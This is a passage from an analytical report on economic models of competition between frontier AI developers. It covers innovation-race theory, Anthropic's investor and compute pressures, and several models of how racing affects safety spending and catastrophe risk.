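This could change if AI that speeds up AI research gives the leader a growing advantage. Followers might then give up, which would give the leader room to ease off again, though by then it would be close to a monopolist. In the meantime, this prospect makes the race fiercer, because a lasting lead is worth far more than one that disappears within months.

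### Does competition speed up innovation at all?

In the patent-race models, the size of the prize is fixed in advance. Economists have argued for much longer about how competition affects the prize.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive progress. Their profits pay for research, and the prospect of such profits motivates it. Nobody will pay to develop an invention if imitators can copy it at once and drive its price down to cost.

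Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less to gain from a better product than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 billion from its current product and could earn $100 billion from a better one. It would gain only $40 billion, because the new product would replace the old one. A newcomer with nothing to replace would gain the full $100 billion. If the research costs $50 billion, only the newcomer would profit from doing it.

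Arrow's monopolist is safe from entry. But if a newcomer will otherwise invent the product and take the market, the monopolist must choose between earning $100 billion and earning nothing, so it has as much reason to innovate as the newcomer. A frontier developer whose new model takes sales from its old one is in this position, because a competitor will take those sales if it holds the new model back.

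*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, accommodates both arguments by distinguishing industries where firms are evenly matched from those where one firm leads. The invented profits below illustrate the mechanism.

| Profit, or gain in profit | Gentle competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two level firms | 30 | 5 |
| A leader | 50 | 50 |
| A laggard | 0 | 0 |
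| Gain from pulling ahead | 20 | 45 |
| Gain from catching up | 30 | 5 |

Fierce competition leaves little profit for firms that are level with their rivals, so they work harder to get ahead. It also reduces the reward for catching up, so laggards work less. Where competition is gentle, laggards catch up and then ease off, so most industries are level and more competition speeds innovation. Where competition is already fierce, level firms soon separate. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern called the "inverted U".

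Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Patents record only research that succeeded, and AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so the numbers don't carry over to AI, though the mechanism may. Frontier developers are nearly level, and followers quickly drive down the price of last year's capabilities. A developer escapes that price competition by releasing something better, and competition speeds up research most under these conditions.

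### Investors and computing contracts

In these models, a firm can stop spending whenever racing is no longer worthwhile. Real developers may find it hard to stop because they have made promises to investors and suppliers.

DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. It had been aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026). A 5% annual return on $2 trillion would require profits of $100 billion a year, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, a rate of less than $70 billion a year. Investors who pay that price are therefore counting on the company to grow much larger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling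 AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

Shareholders can't order Anthropic to hurry. A company owned by Anthropic's founders controls 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders, according to the prospectus, and the trust described earlier can elect most of the board. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre and reduce the pay of employees who hold shares.

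The computing contracts are probably a stronger pressure, because they don't depend on anyone's vote or patience. A company with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 might lose a fifth of its sales while it tests a model for longer. If its costs fall in proportion, it takes in 80, spends 72 and makes a profit of 8. If it has committed to all of the costs in advance, it still spends 90 and loses 10. Most of Anthropic's computing contracts commit it in advance like this, and Kahn quotes its warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

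Such contracts also make the next training run look cheap, since the company owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. It could use them for safety research or serving customers instead. Mills reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has similarly suggested that companies should not use their computing power to improve models. But this would give up most of what the investors were paying for.

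How much these pressures matter depends on who has the authority to resist them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards have the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has little practical power to pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk given what other developers' AI already does.

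### Better us than them

Anthropic justifies its existence with a similar argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said that safety research needs frontier models because many dangers and remedies appear only in the largest systems. It also worried about speeding up the field. It had held back its first Claude model, trained in the spring of 2022, and released Claude only once it was less far ahead of what others offered. Its position is now bolder. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the company as making "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. They call commercial success central to the company's mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

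Rough arithmetic shows when a careful developer reduces risk by joining the race. Suppose each existing developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it led the field, and the careful newcomer would have a 5% chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 10% to 8.3%. But another serious competitor also makes everyone hurry, and if that raises every developer's risk by more than a fifth, the newcomer has made the world more dangerous. If the newcomer overestimated its rivals' carelessness and their risk was 6% rather than 10%, a relative increase of about 6% is enough to cancel the benefit.

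Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, claims a further benefit that the arithmetic leaves out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the example, if Anthropic's influence cut the other developers' risk from 10% to 8%, the overall risk would be 7%, and the hurry would have to raise it by more than two-fifths to cancel the benefit.

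Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, left in the summer of 2026 partly because he doubted that the bet was paying off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter published in late November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company's founders were sincere. But he argues that if people believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they will also see keeping it ahead as doing good, and can more easily justify almost any compromise that keeps it there. He writes that the company first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and now considers it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

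His more original point is that developers have an incentive to think badly of their rivals. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it cannot trust anyone else to lead. The better it thinks of OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes, so both the company and its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. The arithmetic above supports his point. When the rivals' risk falls from 10% to 6%, there is almost no case for joining the race, although nothing about the newcomer has changed. Zarkesh says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

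Zarkesh's letter is valuable as an account of the mood inside Anthropic, because few people leave the company and write about it. It is weaker evidence for his larger claim, that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He does not estimate how much slower the others would have moved without Anthropic. He also credits the company with real sacrifices that a company willing to do anything to stay ahead would not have made, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*.

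So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is undecided on whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others, but argues that anyone who tries takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed changing them through limits on the pace of development, agreed across the industry and then between countries. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was the first, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company likewise told investors in its prospectus that it won't pace development by itself.

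The belief becomes more dangerous when several companies share it. In the Tullock contest, three firms that care only about profit and compete for $90 billion spend $60 billion between them. If each firm also distrusts the others enough to value keeping them from the lead at $60 billion, it behaves as though the prize were $150 billion. Each then spends about $33 billion, for a total of $100 billion. That is more than the winner will earn, so each firm loses money on average.

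Distrust also makes it harder to agree to stop. Every method of limiting the pace would favour some companies over others, and Zarkesh expects each company to find reasonable-sounding objections to the methods that favour its rivals. Faisal reports that Zarkesh wants Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to talk directly. Zarkesh's example of a first move is OpenAI's publication in November of its models' training losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that developers normally guard closely. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would do the same. Zarkesh acknowledges that the figure is only a very rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may have chosen it because a limit based on it would suit OpenAI.

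## When does a race make developers cut safety?

Developers that distrust each other spend more on racing, but they don't necessarily spend less on safety. Whether they do depends on what they would gain by cutting it. A developer that could finish six months sooner by skipping its tests is under far more pressure to skip them than one that would save a week. Neither has much reason to hurry if coming second is nearly as good as coming first.

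*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these considerations into a short model that much of the later work extends or disputes.

### A race to build the first AI

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

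A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If dropping every precaution would save a team six months, then with µ = 2 the most capable team could be up to a year ahead of the least capable before any team cut corners.

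### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all *n* teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the two are equal:

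*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, safety is 1 and there is no risk, even though each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%. A small safety cut of ε adds ε/µ to a team's chance of winning, however many rivals it has, but a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about whether its own AI is safe.

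### When teams know their own capability

A team that knows its own capability but not the others' can adjust its safety to its chances of winning. Suppose one of the same two teams always sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is the other half, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the other team has capability *c* and chooses safety *s*, it wins with probability *c* − *s*, and its AI then works with probability *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *c*/2. So when both teams set safety at half their capability, neither can raise its expected payoff by changing, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

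The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. The general rule is *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they rarely win and so have little to lose.

### When everyone can see who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can safely choose

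*s* = Δ/*e*.

If full precautions take six months and enmity (*e*) is 1, a leader that is two months ahead can take a third of them. At half that enmity, it can take two-thirds. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk averaged over all possible leads is 5/12, which is higher than when teams know only their own capability.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the extra danger comes from close races. The average lead is 2/3, the same as the average safety when teams know only their own capability. But leads vary a lot. A six-month lead is enough for complete safety, so a longer one adds no more, while a leader in a close race can take almost no precautions without losing its lead. Teams that don't know the race is close don't cut safety as far.

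The formulas give these risks of disaster for other numbers of teams, levels of enmity and values of µ.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability. With two teams, a team cuts safety only if its capability is below 2. The winner is below 2 only if both teams are, which happens 4% of the time. With five teams the competition is fiercer, so any team below 5 cuts safety. But all five are below 5 only 3% of the time, and the best of them is then usually not far below 5, so the average risk in those cases is a sixth, compared with a third for two teams.

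Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Enmity needn't mean dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage, or because the firm depends on the wider economy, which a disaster would damage. A developer that would be 90% as well off with a rival's success as with its own has an enmity of 0.1. At that level, a lead of about three weeks is enough for the developer to take all six months of precautions, and the risk with public capabilities falls from 42% to 5%.

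Frontier developers have some reason for low enmity, since the runner-up can still sell a good product. But their distrust of each other raises enmity, and so would the belief that the first company to automate its research will leave everyone else behind.

### Is it dangerous for developers to know too much?

Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information complicates the case for developers being more open. Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its training losses as a first step towards trust. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such figures could make the race more dangerous if they showed that the leading companies were equally advanced.

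*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), attributes the result to the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. In a real race, luck also matters. One team may find a better algorithm while another relies on more computing power, and nobody can be sure which approach will work first.

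Two equally capable developers with *e* = 1 cut safety further when a cut does more to raise their chance of winning. If the highest score always wins, any tiny cut turns an even chance into a certain victory, and both developers end up with no safety at all. Suppose instead that a cut of 0.1 raises a developer's chance of winning by only five percentage points. A cut of ε then adds 0.5*s*ε to its expected payoff and subtracts 0.5ε. Because *s* is at most 1, the developer has no reason to go below complete safety. If the same cut of 0.1 raises its chance by 20 points, safety falls to a quarter of the maximum.

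Emery and colleagues find that developers compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. The second effect dominates only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Small leads are probably not highly decisive in AI development, since the lead keeps changing. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests, though it might be stronger near the end of a race that one breakthrough could settle.

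### Racing for something not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which have no budgets. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, more of those resources go to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

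A simpler model with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Each of *n* equal firms spends a fraction *v* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. As in a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 10% plus *v*, because safety spending can't remove the last 10%. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. A disaster is worth −300 to every firm, whoever causes it.

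If a firm moves a small fraction ε of its resources from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*v*), and winning is worth 100(0.9 − *v*) more than losing. But the firm has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and a disaster is then more likely by ε. That would cost it the prize of 100 as well as the 300, so the expected cost is 400ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

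*v* = 0.9(*n* − 1)/(5*n* − 1).

| Firms | Spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected value of winning | Expected value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% | +20 | −60 |
| 3 | 13% | 23% | +9 | −69 |
| 5 | 15% | 25% | 0 | −75 |
| 10 | 17% | 27% | −6 | −80 |

When more firms compete, each one is less likely to be the firm whose carelessness does the damage, so it puts a smaller share of its resources into safety. The industry's total resources are the same in every row, so the larger share that goes into speed also makes AGI arrive sooner.

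The critical number of firms here is five. With ten firms, even the winner expects to lose 6, and everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still suffers if one of the other nine causes a disaster. It loses about 79 on average, compared with about 72 if it stays in.

Dziuda explains the decision in the same way in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which deals mainly with states, goes further and concludes that a catastrophe that hits all players equally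 cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, so making it worse would not slow them down.

That conclusion assumes that a player can't affect the risk by holding back. In the example, a larger disaster does make firms more careful. If the loss were 900 instead of 300, two firms would each devote about 4% of their resources to speed instead of 10%.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can then pay for more safety work as well as more speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. There are three or four developers at the frontier, but it is unclear whether that is above or below the critical number for AI, which depends on how large the prize is, how bad the disaster would be and how much risk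 safety work removes. Developers disagree about all of these.

### Whose carelessness causes the disaster?

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* found that recklessness is worst with two competitors and declines as more join. By Polborn's formula, this holds as long as the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

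In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the developer with the strongest technology is the most likely to win. But if any developer loosens its restrictions past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the least restrained developer.

The effect of an extra competitor depends on whether a developer can cause a disaster without winning the race. If it can, then with ten developers, a little extra recklessness seldom changes who wins, but the reckless developer still bears the full added risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the simplified one with the budgets, recklessness causes a disaster only if the reckless developer wins, which happens a tenth of the time among ten equal developers.

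In Polborn's model, ten developers at the same level of restriction are no more dangerous than one, but this result depends on the assumption that they all face the same unknown limit. If their accidents were independent, the risks would add up, and a larger group could be more dangerous even if each developer were more careful. For example, two developers with a 1% risk each would create a combined risk of about 2%, while ten with a 0.5% risk each would create one of nearly 5%.

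The most reckless developer also has a great deal of influence in the model. A developer that is stricter than the least restrained one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, and only the most reckless developer's preferences determine which levels are possible. Even if every developer fears a catastrophe far more than it wants to win, they can all end up with minimal restrictions when a small technical advantage is enough to win.

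Emery and colleagues consider an intermediate case in which the overall risk depends partly on the winner's safety and partly on the losers'. For plausible values, the race gets more dangerous as the risk depends more on the losers. This is partly because losers tend to be weaker developers, which cut more corners. Each developer can also rely on the others' precautions, much as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions.

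AI seems likely to involve both kinds of risk. A developer that trails by six months can still release a model that helps someone make a weapon, but a system capable of taking control from people might come only from the leader, at least at first. Adding a competitor could therefore affect the two risks differently, so a single answer about whether competition is safe would be misleading.

### Cheaper computing power

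A fall in the price of computing power is like a larger budget for every developer. In 2023 Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled how this affects safety. One of the three, writing as quevivasbien in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that the effect depends on how fast the cost of safety grows as systems become more capable.

Suppose cheaper computing lets identical developers double both their systems' capability and their safety work. The world becomes more dangerous if a system that is twice as capable needs three times as much safety work to be equally safe, and safer if it needs only one and a half times as much. It isn't obvious which is closer to the truth for AI. People find it harder to check long and complicated work by AI agents, but more capable AI can do more of the checking.

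The model also suggests that safety is highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when developers are evenly matched. Safety can be especially low when one developer has only a slight lead, because the others may cut safety to catch up.

Backing whichever developer cares most about safety can therefore backfire. A subsidy for the careful developer can push its competitors to take more risks to keep up, while a subsidy for a competitor may not push the careful developer to do the same. Helping the careful developer is usually better if its competitor believes there is almost no danger, but it is unclear whom to help if their views of the danger differ only a little. The same problem applies to Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier.

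### Waiting for someone else to go first

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong and colleagues' race model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' version of it are both static, so no developer can stop and see whether its rival stops too.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release products too early or too late. Firms release too early when being first brings a large advantage, and they are more likely to do so if their technologies are similar. But a firm may instead wait to see what happens to a rival's product, and then too few firms enter.

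For example, a new kind of AI agent might have a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would cost its developer 1,000 in lawsuits and lost customers. If a competitor is about to release a similar agent, waiting three months to see whether the flaw appears saves an expected 100, so the developer should wait if the delay would lose it less than that in sales. Waiting works only if another developer releases first, and it doesn't protect against an accident that kills everyone.

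### What if safety helps a product win?

Armstrong and colleagues derive all their results by scoring each team as *c* − *s*, so safety always counts against a team. But some safety work improves the product. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can make it both more helpful and less likely to give dangerous advice. A company is more likely to let an AI agent handle its accounts if it trusts the agent not to delete them. Emery and colleagues mention earlier work by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress complement each other.

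The model is easy to adapt. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of speed, but wins back a fraction *b* of this by making the product work or sell better. The score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*. If no team knows any capability, each now chooses

*s* = µ/((1 − *b*)*en*).

At *b* = 0.5, teams choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If *b* is 1 or more, safety doesn't set a team back in the race, and every team chooses the maximum.

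The same change lowers the risk however much the teams know, because a lower net cost of safety has the same effect as a larger µ. At *b* = 0.8, a race with µ = 2 behaves like one with µ = 10. With two teams and public capabilities, the risk therefore drops from 42% to just under 10%. With five teams, it drops from 67% to 22%, which is much lower but still very high.

This assumes that every bit of safety work helps the product equally. More realistically, some of it helps the product enough to make up for the time it takes, and the rest doesn't. In the earlier example, five teams that know neither their own nor their rivals' capabilities choose a safety level of 0.4. If they discover that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow them down, because customers like the results, they will certainly do that work. But in equilibrium their total safety is still 0.4, because each team cuts its other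 safety work, which does slow it down, from 0.4 to 0.1.

If the teams had kept their costly work at 0.4, total safety would have been 0.7. Winning would then have been worth more, because the winner's AI would have been more likely to work, and cutting safety would have raised a team's chance of winning by just as much as before. The teams therefore cut costly work until total safety is back at 0.4, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. The risk would fall only if the free work alone took safety above 0.4, and the teams would then do no costly safety work.

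The important question is therefore whether a developer that already does everything its customers reward would gain or lose by doing more safety work. Customers can't see most of that extra work, such as two more months spent checking whether a model would behave differently if it appeared that nobody was watching. Showing that safe products sell better than unsafe ones doesn't answer this question.

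## How much does competition speed up AI, and can rival developers slow down on their own?

In most of the race models above, each developer decides once how careful to be. These models show when competition makes developers cut corners, but not how many months competition takes off AI development or how a developer would respond if a rival slowed down. Two economic models from autumn 2026 address these questions. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies a race between three developers. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* works out when two rivals would hold back without a government making them.

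### Why slowing down alone doesn't pay

Gan's race covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. A developer at full speed puts half into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and better models make research more productive, so progress accelerates. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

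A catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, would wipe out all three developers. Its hazard rate, the chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet, is

(*danger of having models this capable* + *danger of each step up* × *speed*) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

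Slower developers therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. In the baseline case, the gain from knowing more is about four times the loss from the extra time. If all three slowed down enough to finish a month later, their chance of getting through the takeoff would rise by about 8.3%, from 25% to a little over 27%. The month's wait would reduce the value of success to them by only 0.25%, because they discount the future by 3% a year.

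All three developers would gain by slowing down together, but one that slows down alone gains much less. The other two carry on, so the chance of getting through safely rises by only a third as much, or about 2.75%. The developer also falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership. A year's head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from one in three to 55%, and a developer that is a month late loses about 2.5% of everything it stands to gain. Waiting loses it another 0.25%, so the total loss is 2.75%, which cancels out the benefit of slowing down.

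Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the gain and the cost match when each developer uses half its computing power for capability research. The model takes a racing speed as given and shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce it, rather than predicting how fast developers race.

### Eighteen months or nearly six years

A common rule would set the same research share for all three developers, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. The table compares it with the race, and with versions of the race that remove one pressure at a time. (The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.)

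| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the harm its research does to all three | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Being early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

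The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the other pressure, which is that each developer counts only the harm to itself. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counts the harm to all three, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A developer that counts a third of the harm it does will accept three times as much harm for any given gain, and most of what it gains from speed is a better chance at the prize.

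With a research share of 0.06%, developers would still make some progress because their computing power would keep doubling. After 69 months they would have almost 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what they used for research at the start of the full-speed race. This assumes that they keep buying chips at the same rate for nearly six years while barely improving their models, which seems unlikely because investors are paying for better models. If computing power grew more slowly, the same share would take far longer than 69 months.

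The last row may be more realistic if the rule covers only American developers, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A 12-month delay still removes more than a third of the risk.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are model inputs that Gan took from AI Futures Project's August 2026 policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these figures "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about the speed and danger of a takeoff. Gan also took the number of developers and a 40% risk of catastrophe from the same example, and uses the 40% to work out how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In the original, 40% was the risk under a system of government risk limits, but Gan treats it as the risk after a 12-month pause.

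Given those inputs, the model itself produces only the 69 months and the 6%. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%. The common rule then lowers the risk to about 4% and, by the same timing formula, lengthens the takeoff to about four years. The contest explains less of the gap in this case, 69% or 20% depending on the order, and 44% on average.

The speed of the race depends heavily on the number of developers. With two, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, each spends 95%, the takeoff lasts 15 months and the risk is 81%. That difference is uncomfortably large, since the real frontier has three developers and "maybe" a fourth. With the other 5% spent on safety, the four developers would also have no computing power left for customers, and so no revenue. This is possible in the model only because sales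 don't count towards their payoff. The results for the common rule vary less. When the full-speed takeoff is anywhere from 9 to 36 months, the common rule makes it last 63 to 84 months, with a risk of 4% to 10%.

The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers settle on a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so lingering at a dangerous level is riskier, and a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to stop almost completely or to go flat out. This is a serious limitation, because Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. If the contest keeps its baseline strength and the full-speed takeoff takes 9 months, all three developers go flat out, finish in 7 months and run a 77% risk.

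The calibration also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Developers would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize for being early, because they are impatient and count only a third of a fairly small danger. It fails too if a 12-month pause would still leave a risk above 49%, or if more than 79% of the danger comes from having capable models rather than from building the next ones. In both cases, delay improves safety less. At the extreme, if developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

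### One careful developer, open research and audits

Gan finds that if one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06% without waiting for the others, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, described earlier, is more encouraging. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals could respond to a small slowdown in either direction. When one developer eases off, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is very large compared with what they would have without it, a further increase in their odds adds proportionally less to their value, so they ease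 off too. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three developers, the threshold is a prize three times as large as what each would have without it, which is exactly the ratio in the model's baseline case. Nobody has measured which side of the threshold real developers are on.

Open research could slow the race without any rule. If every developer immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also advance all three, so each would take account of all the danger it added. They would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

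The real market is far from this. Since January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. In Gan's contest, a four-month head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 35%. Releasing a model also doesn't reveal everything about how its developer built it. And full publication would help foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out.

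The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading companies promised safety controls and outside audits, sets no limit on speed. In the model, the race therefore stays as fast as before, but the risk could fall if the audits made developers spend more on safety. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25% and put the rest into capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. That is a larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping. A common rule with the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4%.

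Gan sets these safety shares instead of letting developers choose them. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers, so if they could choose, they would put all their computing power into safety. The model is therefore little help in determining whether competition makes developers put less into safety, and is more useful for studying the speed of AI development.

### Two rivals that can respond to each other

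Gan's developers each pick a research share and keep to it, so none can respond if a rival later speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each immediately sees what the other is doing. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' full speed. Both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that ends their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

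Racing means always developing AI at full speed. Pacing means deliberately going slower so that safety work can keep up. Here, two firms that were level at the threshold would both advance at speed *g*. If one pulled ahead, the other would race until it caught up.

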